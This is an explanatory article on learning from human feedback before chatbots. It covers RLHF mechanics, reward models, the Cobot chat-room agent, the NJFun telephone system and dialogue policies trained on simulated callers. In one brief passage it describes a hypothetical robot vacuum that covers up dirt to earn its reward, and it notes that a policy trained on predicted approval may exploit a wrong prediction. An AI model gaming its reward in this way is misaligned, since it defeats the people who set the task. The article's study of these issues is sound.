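# Learning from human feedback before language models: robotics, dialogue systems and recommenders

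## What it means to train a machine on human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people's reactions to a system's behaviour shape what the system does next. The reaction may be a button press, a score out of five, a choice between two answers or a click on a headline. Most people who have heard of the method know it from chatbots. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the training method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the series of stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Chat-room characters, telephone services, robots and news pages learned from people's reactions before ChatGPT, some of them about twenty years earlier.

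### The loop

All these systems repeat the same cycle. The system acts, a person reacts, and the system changes so that actions that drew good reactions become more likely.

Reinforcement learning, the field that most of the vocabulary comes from, studies this cycle in general, usually with no person in it. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds of trial and error it learns a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

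A programmer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but for many tasks nobody can. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists ways in which hand-written rewards go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward for planning cancer treatment ought to count a patient's death as infinitely bad, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite numbers, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. When a task has several aims, the designer also has to decide how much weight to give each, often without knowing the right balance.

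People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not write down as a formula. They may not be able to perform it either, which is a reason to use their feedback instead of having the machine copy their demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learners trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, while a person can judge a performance without being close to the best at the task.

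Replacing a reward formula with a person assumes that people give reward the way a formula would. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined that assumption by studying how people taught a simulated robot. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that a trainer's feedback depends on the learner's current behavior, which no ordinary reward formula allows for.

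### The vocabulary

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to heat below 70°F and otherwise switch off. Many policies assign probabilities to actions. A chatbot's policy gives every possible next word some chance of appearing, so the same question can produce different answers.

A reward is a number saying how good an action or outcome was. The learner tries to make it large, though usually not at every single moment. A robot crossing a room may have to take several steps that earn nothing before it reaches the door. What the learner maximises is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

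return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose that in ten steps a person will give praise worth 1. With γ at 0.9 that praise is worth about 0.35 now, and with γ at 0.5 it is worth about 0.001. At γ = 0 the learner considers only the immediate reward, while at γ = 1 it counts later praise as much as praise now. An action's value is the average return from taking that action and then following the policy. Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate these values and pick the action with the highest one.

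A contextual bandit is a task with no later steps. The system is given a situation, takes one action and receives the reward for that action only. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", the slot machine.) For example, a news page might pick one story for a visitor's top slot and record whether the visitor clicked. This doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked on a different story, so the system must sometimes try stories that look second-best in case one of them is better.

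Feedback can be explicit, meaning a judgement given on purpose, such as a rating, or implicit, meaning something the system infers from behaviour, such as a click. Explicit feedback is usually clearer but much scarcer. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, put a software agent into LambdaMOO, an online text community, and let its users reward and punish it. Over five months of training, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about twenty a day. A busy news site can collect that many clicks in minutes, but a click may result from interest, a misleading headline or a slip of the finger. Some feedback falls between the two types. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explores training an agent on its trainer's facial expressions, which are only partly deliberate.

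The last pair of terms describes which policy the records come from. In on-policy learning, a system learns from reactions to what its current policy does, like a robot that adjusts after each "good" or "bad" and then tries again. In off-policy learning, it learns about one policy from records produced by another, as when a video site trains a new recommender on last year's clicks, which were reactions to the old recommender's choices. Kaufmann and colleagues say that on-policy training tends to be more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each record because it can reuse old ones. Old records are also incomplete, because they contain no reactions to videos the previous recommender never showed.

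### RLHF for a chatbot, in three steps

The best-known method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Hired contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. This prepared the model to learn from people's judgements.

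1. Collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking is an efficient use of a person's afternoon: four answers contain 6 pairs, and nine contain 36.
2. Fit a reward model. A second network takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
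3. Train the policy against the reward model. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, a cost for moving too far from the starting model, limits how far this can go.

The third step needs no new human judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A reward model is useful mainly because it lets developers use a limited number of human judgements for as much training as their budget allows. The main hazard is that the policy is trained to maximise predicted approval, and the prediction can be wrong.

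The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data also matters here. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were of answers from a model that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations. As the policy changes in the third step, its answers become less like the ones people ranked, but the reward model is still used to score them. One remedy is to have people rank the new answers and then repeat the cycle. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updating both the reward model and the policy with new judgements about once a week.

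### From choices to scores

A comparison does not contain a number. The contractor reports that answer A is better than answer B, and not by how much. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item to the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

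If two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the exponent is −1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. The formula then gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a person picks the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. People's choices are known but the scores are not, so training adjusts the scores to make those choices likely. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one, but training can tolerate such choices because the formula allows for people who are inconsistent or make mistakes.

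Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They also split the contractors into groups and tested their reward models on people whose choices had been left out of training. The models predicted those people's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people whose choices were used in training. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

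The formula uses only the gap between scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same 73%, so a score has no meaning on its own, and comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged 0.

The formula works for a robot's motions as well as for text. A motion's score is its return, the sum of the rewards for its steps, and a learner can infer the rewards for single steps from people's choices between whole motions.

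### One answer or a long sequence

Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a "bandit environment". The model receives a prompt and gives one answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Lambert points out that much of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore does not apply, since there are no changes of state to learn about, the whole answer counts as one action, and developers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting.

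Kaufmann and colleagues show that one can equally well treat each token (a word or piece of one) as an action and the text so far as the state. Even then the problem is simpler than most, since adding a token to a text has an entirely predictable result. The bandit description fits less well when a conversation runs over several turns, because what the chatbot writes affects what the user asks next.

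A robot's task is a sequence of decisions, and each move changes the robot's position and therefore the choices it has next. The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained, made a decision every 33 milliseconds. If a trainer takes one second to say "good", the robot makes about thirty decisions in that time, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of them the praise was for. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

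Asking people for a different kind of judgement shifts difficulty between them and the algorithm but doesn't remove it. In Wirth and colleagues' comparison of the options, judging single actions makes the algorithm's job easy, but the person must foresee each action's long-term consequences. Comparing two complete runs is about the easiest task for a person, who simply looks at how each turned out, but the algorithm must then find the steps that made the difference.

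### Two names for overlapping work

The term RLHF came later than the practice. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term to Ouyang and colleagues and to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which appeared two decades after people began rewarding Cobot.

Preference-based reinforcement learning is the older name for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It covers learning from relative judgements ("this one rather than that one") in tasks made up of many steps. Two research groups introduced the approach independently in 2011, and Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) titled a paper *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Wirth and colleagues sort the field's methods by what the system learns from the judgements: a policy directly, a model of which option people prefer, or a numerical score for behaviour. Chatbot developers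 now call that score a reward model, so RLHF in its usual sense is close to one branch of the older field. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the older term for their 2017 work on game-playing and simulated-robot agents, which language-model papers regularly cite as the origin of RLHF.

The term RLHF has no settled definition. Kaufmann and colleagues prefer a broad one that includes ratings, corrections and implicit feedback as well as comparisons. A narrower definition requires a reward model fitted to human judgements and a policy trained to score well on it. By that definition, Cobot learned from human feedback but not by RLHF, because its users' rewards went directly into the learning algorithm.

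### The main cases by date

| Date | System | Who gave the feedback | Form of the feedback | What the system controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Cobot | Users of an online text community | Rewards and punishments | Its own actions in the chat room |
| 2002 | NJFun | Callers to a telephone information service | Whether the call succeeded | Its side of a spoken dialogue |
| 2006 | Sophie's Kitchen | Participants in a study | A reward signal they set by hand | A simulated robot |
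| 2009 | TAMER | Trainers watching the learner | Scores for its actions | Play in simple games such as Tetris |
| From 2010 | News and video recommenders | Readers and viewers | Mostly clicks | Which item to show |
| 2017 | COACH | Trainers watching the learner | Positive and negative signals | A TurtleBot robot |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues' agents | Human raters | Choices between two short clips | Simulated robots and Atari games |
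| 2018 | Machine translation systems | Readers of the translations | Ratings | The wording of a translation |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Rankings of four to nine answers | Answers to written prompts |

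## Cobot: a chat-room agent rewarded and punished by its users

Cobot learned from the users of LambdaMOO, an online text community that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO was laid out as a mansion, and each room had its own chat channel. Users played named characters, and many had known one another for years. Besides talking, they typed verbs, most of which users had written. For example, typing "comfort buster" showed everyone in the room that the user's character was comforting Buster.

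Researchers at AT&T Labs brought Cobot into this community in September 1999. It logged in as an ordinary user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. At first it spoke only when someone addressed it. Its main service was to count who interacted with whom, so that people could ask which users behaved most like them. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that people directed about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot before this service began, and more than 50 afterwards. Cobot was therefore already popular when the learning experiment started.

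### Nine actions and two kinds of feedback

On 10 May 2000 the team launched a version that could also act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions:

- stay silent
- start a topic, in one of four ways: propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or the political pages of the *Boston Globe*
- start a "roll call", using either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation (two actions)
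- comment on the mood of the room, such as "It sure is quiet"
- introduce two users who had not yet interacted in front of it.

A roll call was a local word game. Someone tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in.

Users could respond with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. The team also counted some verbs people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank". They gave these implicit signals less weight because a hug in LambdaMOO could be a joke or a greeting.

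Cobot credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action until it took the next one. But it still answered questions too, and Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) note in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that people sometimes rewarded or punished one of those answers. The learning algorithm then applied that feedback to the wrong action.

### A separate learner for each user

Cobot learned a separate value function for each user, from that user's feedback alone, and mixed the policies for whoever was in the room. Its designers had three reasons for choosing this over a single value function learned from everyone's feedback.

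People have different tastes, so Cobot had to consider who was present. A single learner could have received a list of those present in its input, but it would have had to learn that the list mattered more than, say, how busy the room was. Using separate learners built this distinction into the design.

Feedback was also scarce, at fewer than 700 training examples a month. With about 250 users, each present or absent, there were 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations of people, and a learner could try only a tiny fraction of them. Treating each user separately made each learning problem small enough for a few rewards to have a visible effect. The designers thought this essential because people who saw no effect would soon stop giving feedback.

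The designers also expected a handful of users to give far more feedback than others. If all users had shared one learner, those few would have decided how Cobot behaved towards everyone. With a separate learner for each user, someone who gave a thousand rewards taught Cobot more about their own tastes but gained no extra influence over how it treated other people.

Mixing the policies was difficult, and the Cobot papers refer readers to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* for the method. One person may give rewards twice as large as another's without caring twice as much, so adding up different people's rewards makes little sense. Shelton therefore compares each person's rewards only with that same person's other rewards, and gives everyone present an equal vote on what the agent does.

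Suppose Ann wants only sports talk and Ben wants an even mix of sports and politics. Ben gets the mix by putting his whole vote on politics. If Ann then leaves and Ben's vote stays the same, he will hear only politics. The method therefore stores each person's preferences and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves. It searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get a result they prefer by changing only their own vote.

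Shelton tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, two people wanted the agent to travel around different loops. Averaging their ideal policies would have kept it near where the loops met most of the time, while the voting method made it pick a loop at random and complete it.

### Users M and S

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, about one every three and a half minutes. It received 3,171 rewards and punishments, roughly one for every twenty actions. Of the 254 users who gave them, 218 gave 20 or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, called User M in the papers, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

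The learned policies for User M and another keen trainer, User S, differed clearly from the uniform policy, which chooses all nine actions equally often:

| | Uniform policy | User S | User M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback events | none | 69 | 594 |
| Favoured action | none | Social commentary | Roll calls |
| Probability of the favoured action | 0.11 for each action | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Entropy of the policy | 2.2 | 1.93 | 0.03 |

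Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Cobot's policy for User S has the same entropy as an even choice among about seven actions. The entropy for User M is so low that the policy must have almost always chosen one of the two kinds of roll call.

For both M and S, the learned policy ranked the nine actions in nearly the same order as the user's rewards did. Cobot's behaviour in the Living Room also shifted towards their preferences when they came in, and back when they left. This is good evidence that the algorithm worked, but weaker evidence that M and S were happier, because it compares each policy with the rewards that produced it.

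For most other users, the learned policy stayed close to the uniform one Cobot had started with, so it had learned little about them. Isbell and colleagues suggest that most of these users gave too little feedback to reveal strong preferences, and that some may not have had any.

A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room.

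### Why reward fell while learning succeeded

The usual sign of success in reinforcement learning is a rise in average reward. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which might suggest that users came to like it less.

The records don't fit that explanation well. If users had become more dissatisfied, punishments should have increased, but the total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, fell too. M and S also gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked and was doing it.

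Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. One is that users' tastes changed while Cobot was learning them. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that excited them at first could later irritate them. The other is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake, whereas a programmed reward would have continued.

The evidence that satisfied users stayed silent is stronger, because M and S gave less feedback while Cobot was following their preferences. However, they may simply have become bored with training. The argument about changing tastes rests mainly on the designers' experience of LambdaMOO, and they admit that it is hard to quantify. LambdaMOO also let people hide all text from a character or object that annoyed them, so irritated users could do that instead of punishing Cobot.

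The study shows that average reward can fall while a system is learning what its most active trainers want. It can't establish how common this is, because it covered one community, whose members were unusually curious about software, and the designers thought it virtually impossible to repeat.

### What an approval rate measures

Any system judged by its approval rate has a similar problem, including a chatbot with a thumbs-up button. The rate depends on who responds as well as on how good the answers are.

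Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Only 44% of the ratings will be positive. Now suppose the chatbot improves until 90% are satisfied, but the novelty wears off and only 0.4% of satisfied users leave a rating. The positive share falls to 42%, although the share of dissatisfied users has halved.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a working chatbot for which 34% of answers were good according to user ratings, but 83% were good after correction. They then simulated sparse ratings on a public set of chatbot answers, treating scores from the language model GPT-4 as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it rough information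 about how often people leave each kind of rating. Without that information, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points.

### Who leaves feedback on chatbots

Recent studies find that chatbot users give explicit feedback even less often than Cobot's users did. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on 0.6% of turns. The researchers also had a language model look for signs of satisfaction or frustration in the developers' next messages. It rated about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, though its labels matched human ones only 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to correct a bad answer but don't need to reply to a good one. Cobot's satisfied trainers were similarly silent.

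In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. Users gave it to about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a conversation and mostly in certain kinds of chat, such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. A model trained on these reactions therefore learns most about what pleases people in those conversations.

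Han and colleagues tested several versions of their chatbot at the same time on randomly assigned users, so if users lost interest as the novelty wore off, every version would be affected. This avoided a difficulty faced by Cobot's designers, who could only compare earlier months with later ones. However, random assignment doesn't show what the majority of users, who gave no feedback, thought.

Some people stay silent for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they did when a conversation went wrong. Many rephrased the request, started again or finished the job themselves. Several of the less experienced users had not known that they could give feedback. Others knew what they wanted but found it hard to explain what was wrong. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but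 they do show that silent users may have given up.

### Reward models for individuals

Most reward models for chatbots use the pooled design that Cobot's team rejected. *PerSPL* (2026) describes how these models combine everyone's comparisons into a single standard for a good response, which can hide systematic disagreements. Han and colleagues likewise trained one model on all users' Love reactions. People who give more feedback have more influence on a pooled model unless the developers correct for it.

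Personalised reward models try to predict each user's judgements separately. Unlike Cobot's learners, they usually share information between users, because one person's comparisons are too few to train a large model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make the shared and personal parts explicit:

score for user u = e · V(w + dᵤ)

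Here e is a list of numbers representing the prompt and answer, and V is a small set of scoring rules that all users share. The weights w measure how much the population as a whole cares about each rule, and dᵤ measures how user u differs. Setting dᵤ to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the researchers could measure what personalization added.

Adding the personal part produced no detectable improvement. The test on a dataset called Community Alignment used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model, and adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Users with at least 200 comparisons showed no benefit either. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone.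 A second dataset, PRISM, also showed no reliable gain.

The method could find personal preferences when they were strong. After Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could still have missed preferences that were weaker or took a different form.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test. It gave each user somebody else's fitted settings and checked whether the systems then selected different texts. For every trained method, the swap changed the score for word overlap with the user's real text by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

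These results resemble the near-uniform policies Cobot learned for most of its users, but lack of data explains them less well, since some people in Community Alignment had made hundreds of choices. The kind of choice may matter more. User M was choosing between a word game, a newspaper quotation and silence, and could easily have a strong favourite. Two competent answers to the same question differ much less, so choosing between them reveals less about people's tastes.

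## NJFun and the spoken dialogue systems tuned on callers

A spoken dialogue system is a program that people talk to, usually by telephone, for a task such as finding a train. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, and a component called the dialogue manager chooses what the system does next. Recognisers in the 1990s made many mistakes, so much of a designer's work was deciding how to deal with them. A system might open with "How may I help you?", which lets callers state everything at once but produces answers that are harder to recognise. Or it might ask for the name of a town, which is slower but less prone to errors. After each answer, the system could carry on or check what it had heard, which catches errors but makes the call longer.

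Experts disagreed about these choices. Design teams usually settled them by building a few versions, having people call each one and comparing the results. Every version needed its own callers, so a team could test only a handful.

### Dialogue as a sequence of decisions

In the late 1990s, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert proposed treating dialogue design as a reinforcement learning problem. Their paper *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) describes a dialogue system as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task made up of successive choices. The state is a summary of the conversation so far, such as "town heard with low confidence, time not yet asked". The action is the system's next move, and the main reward usually comes when the call ends. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and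 action, so the state must include anything from earlier in the call that still matters.

This approach learns more from each call because it evaluates single moves instead of whole systems, so one call provides some evidence about every decision made during it. The hard part is choosing what the state includes. If it includes the whole transcript, almost no state occurs twice, and the system can't apply what it learned from one call to the next. But a state with too little information makes the system treat situations that need different moves as the same.

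### NJFun's states and training calls

NJFun was a telephone service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used it in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* to test whether reinforcement learning would work with human callers, since Levin and colleagues had used simulated ones. Two of the team, Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns, also worked on Cobot.

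To search its database, NJFun needed a type of activity, a town and a time of day. Its state recorded only seven things:

- whether it had greeted the caller
- which of the three facts it was working on
- how confident the recogniser was, or whether the caller had confirmed or denied the answer
- whether it had an answer for that fact
- how many times it had asked
- whether the recogniser had been listening for a narrow or a wide range of answers
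- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call.

Only 62 combinations could occur. In 20 of them the right move was obvious, so the designers hard-coded it. In each of the other 42 they allowed two sensible moves. The choice was either between a more open and a more restrictive question, or between confirming an answer and moving on. That gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

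For training, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project each had six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. Whenever NJFun had a choice, it picked one of the two moves at random. Of the 311 complete calls, 156 began with the open question and 155 with the restrictive one, which provided good evidence about both.

The reward was 1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise. Callers also rated each call "good", "so-so" or "bad" and filled in a survey, but the team did not use these opinions for training.

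The researchers then counted what had followed each move. If NJFun had confirmed an answer 50 times in some state and 20 of those calls had gone on to a particular next state, the estimated probability of that step would be 0.4. With these estimates they could calculate the value Q of each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the average immediate reward, P is the estimated probability of reaching the next state s′, and "max" means the system takes the best available action a′ there. The calculation starts with rough values and repeats until they stop changing. Singh and colleagues used no discounting (γ = 1).

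The learned policy started with an open question. If that didn't yield an activity, it asked a restrictive question. When asking for the town, it generally used a question that still let the caller add other details. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, with a different threshold for each fact. The designers said they would not have predicted this pattern of follow-up questions.

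### What improved and what did not

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to a version of NJFun that used the learned policy. They completed 64% of their tasks, compared with 52% in training. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the policy had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Range | Training calls | Test calls | p-value |
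|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed exactly (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.059 |
| Task completed, with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Facts recognised correctly | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's rating | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "It was easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "I knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
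| "NJFun understood what I said" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

All three measures based on the system's records improved, but none of the callers' opinions changed significantly. Very good and very bad opinions both became less common, and the researchers had no firm explanation for this.

The gains also depended on callers' experience with NJFun. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each caller's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. Two thirds of the training tasks came from people who had already used NJFun at least twice, so the learned policy may have suited practised callers better and might not have helped a service used mainly by first-time callers.

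The comparison with hand-written policies is weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match a given policy, and averaged their rewards. The learned policy scored 0.67 on 12 such calls. The best of five standard policies scored 0.27 on 11 calls by always asking open questions and always confirming. But the researchers had chosen the learned policy using these same calls, so its score was probably too high. With new callers it scored 0.27, the same as the standard policy's estimate. Eleven calls are too few to show that the two were equally good, but the experiment doesn't show that the learned policy was better than the best hand-written one.

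### PARADISE: predicting satisfaction from the call

Two members of the NJFun team, Marilyn Walker and Diane Litman, had already helped develop a way to bring callers' opinions into the reward. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, predict how satisfied a caller will be from measurements of the call:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the length of the call or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts the measurements on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Linear regression sets the weights α and wᵢ to the values that best reproduce satisfaction ratings from a survey.

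Kappa corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts that the system and caller got right, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. If a train service gets 79.5% of facts right and chance would give 7.9%, κ is 0.716/0.921, or about 0.78. Correcting for chance allows a task with two possible answers to be compared to a task with fifty.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for two train services. Service A confirmed everything and succeeded more often, but its calls averaged 27 repair utterances, against 10 for Service B. Regression on 16 imaginary callers gave

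performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

In these data, repairs counted almost twice as much as success, so B scored 0.44 and A scored −0.44. Call length dropped out of the formula because it was almost perfectly correlated with the number of repairs.

Once the weights are known, the formula can score new calls without a survey. It is an early form of reward model, although it has only a few hand-picked inputs and is fitted to ratings instead of comparisons. Walker and colleagues used a learned reward to train a telephone email service in 1998, and Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon later trained a dialogue policy on a PARADISE-style reward.

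The original paper warned against assuming that a formula fitted to one system would work for another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests of whether formulas carried over between three working systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. Formulas fitted elsewhere predicted satisfaction much better for the train service than for voice dialling, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. To use it, researchers also need to know whether the task succeeded. They can check that when they set the task, but in an ordinary call they don't know what the caller wanted.

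### Practising on simulated callers

NJFun's designers kept the state small partly because they had only 311 calls. Other groups generated as many calls as they liked with a user simulator, a program that imitates a caller. They fitted the simulator to recordings of human callers and then trained the dialogue manager on it. Most also tested the result on the same simulator.

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, examined that habit. They fitted three simulators to 697 recorded calls to flight-booking systems:

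- The Bigram model chose each reply according to how often callers had given it after the same system move. It had no goal, so it could contradict itself during a call.
- The Levin model allowed only replies that made sense after the system's question.
- The Pietquin model added a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

The researchers trained a policy on each simulator for 100,000 calls. The task was to obtain and confirm four facts about a flight. They gave the finished policies 25 points for each fact obtained and 25 more for each one confirmed, and subtracted a point for every system move.

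The Bigram policy scored 129.9 on the Bigram simulator it was trained on, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system, but 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator. The policy often repeated what it had heard ("a flight to London") without asking anything, and waited for a reply. The Bigram simulator replied often enough for this to work, but the Pietquin simulator usually stayed silent, so the policy wasted many turns. Policies trained on the two better simulators did about as well on the Bigram simulator as the Bigram policy did.

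All three policies had another fault, which the scores did not show. They began by asking for all four facts at once, because none of the simulators had difficulty answering such a question. Human callers would probably have given long, hard-to-recognise answers or hung up. Schatzmann and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the policies. Testing on a different simulator reveals when a policy depends on one simulator's quirks, but not when all the simulators share a mistake.

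As a further check, the team measured whether recorded calls went better when the system's moves happened to resemble those of a learned policy. The correlation was weak, at 0.28 for the Pietquin policy and 0.16 for the Bigram policy. The policies ranked in the same order as in the simulator tests, but the team did not try any of them on new callers.

### Asking for a rating only when it is needed

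Another Cambridge team, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), tried to train a dialogue system without a simulator and without knowing the caller's goal. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, they trained a telephone restaurant guide and its reward model at the same time, using ratings from paid callers. Callers rated a call by saying whether they had found all the information they were looking for.

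Such ratings are unreliable. In one example, a caller who was supposed to get a restaurant's phone number and address forgot to ask for the address and still reported success. Callers also answered carelessly. Asking after every call is also a nuisance.

The system first turned each call into a list of 64 numbers. A neural network had learned to do this by compressing and reconstructing 8,565 earlier calls, without using any ratings. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar past cases and also calculates how uncertain the prediction is. It measured the similarity of two calls d and d′ as

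k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σ²

The first part is largest when the calls are alike, and l controls how quickly it shrinks as they differ. The noise term σ² lets similar calls have different ratings, so one odd rating doesn't change the predictions much.

At first the system asked for a rating after every call. Over the first 50 calls, it narrowed this to calls whose predicted chance of success was between 15% and 85%. Machine-learning researchers call this way of choosing questions active learning, and the robot and game-playing agents trained on comparisons also used a version of it. When the dialogue system asked for a rating, the caller's answer determined the reward, and otherwise the prediction did. A successful call earned 20 points, minus one for each turn.

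Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward, training three policies with each. The table gives the share of calls that callers rated successful.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, used only if an automatic check agreed | 85.0% | not run |
| Predictor trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% | not run |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
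| Gaussian process | 91.7% | 90.9% |

In the first period, the last three methods did not differ significantly. In the second, the Gaussian process was significantly better than using every rating, and it needed far fewer ratings. With it, the system asked callers for a rating 454 times across 2,550 training calls, or about 150 times per policy.

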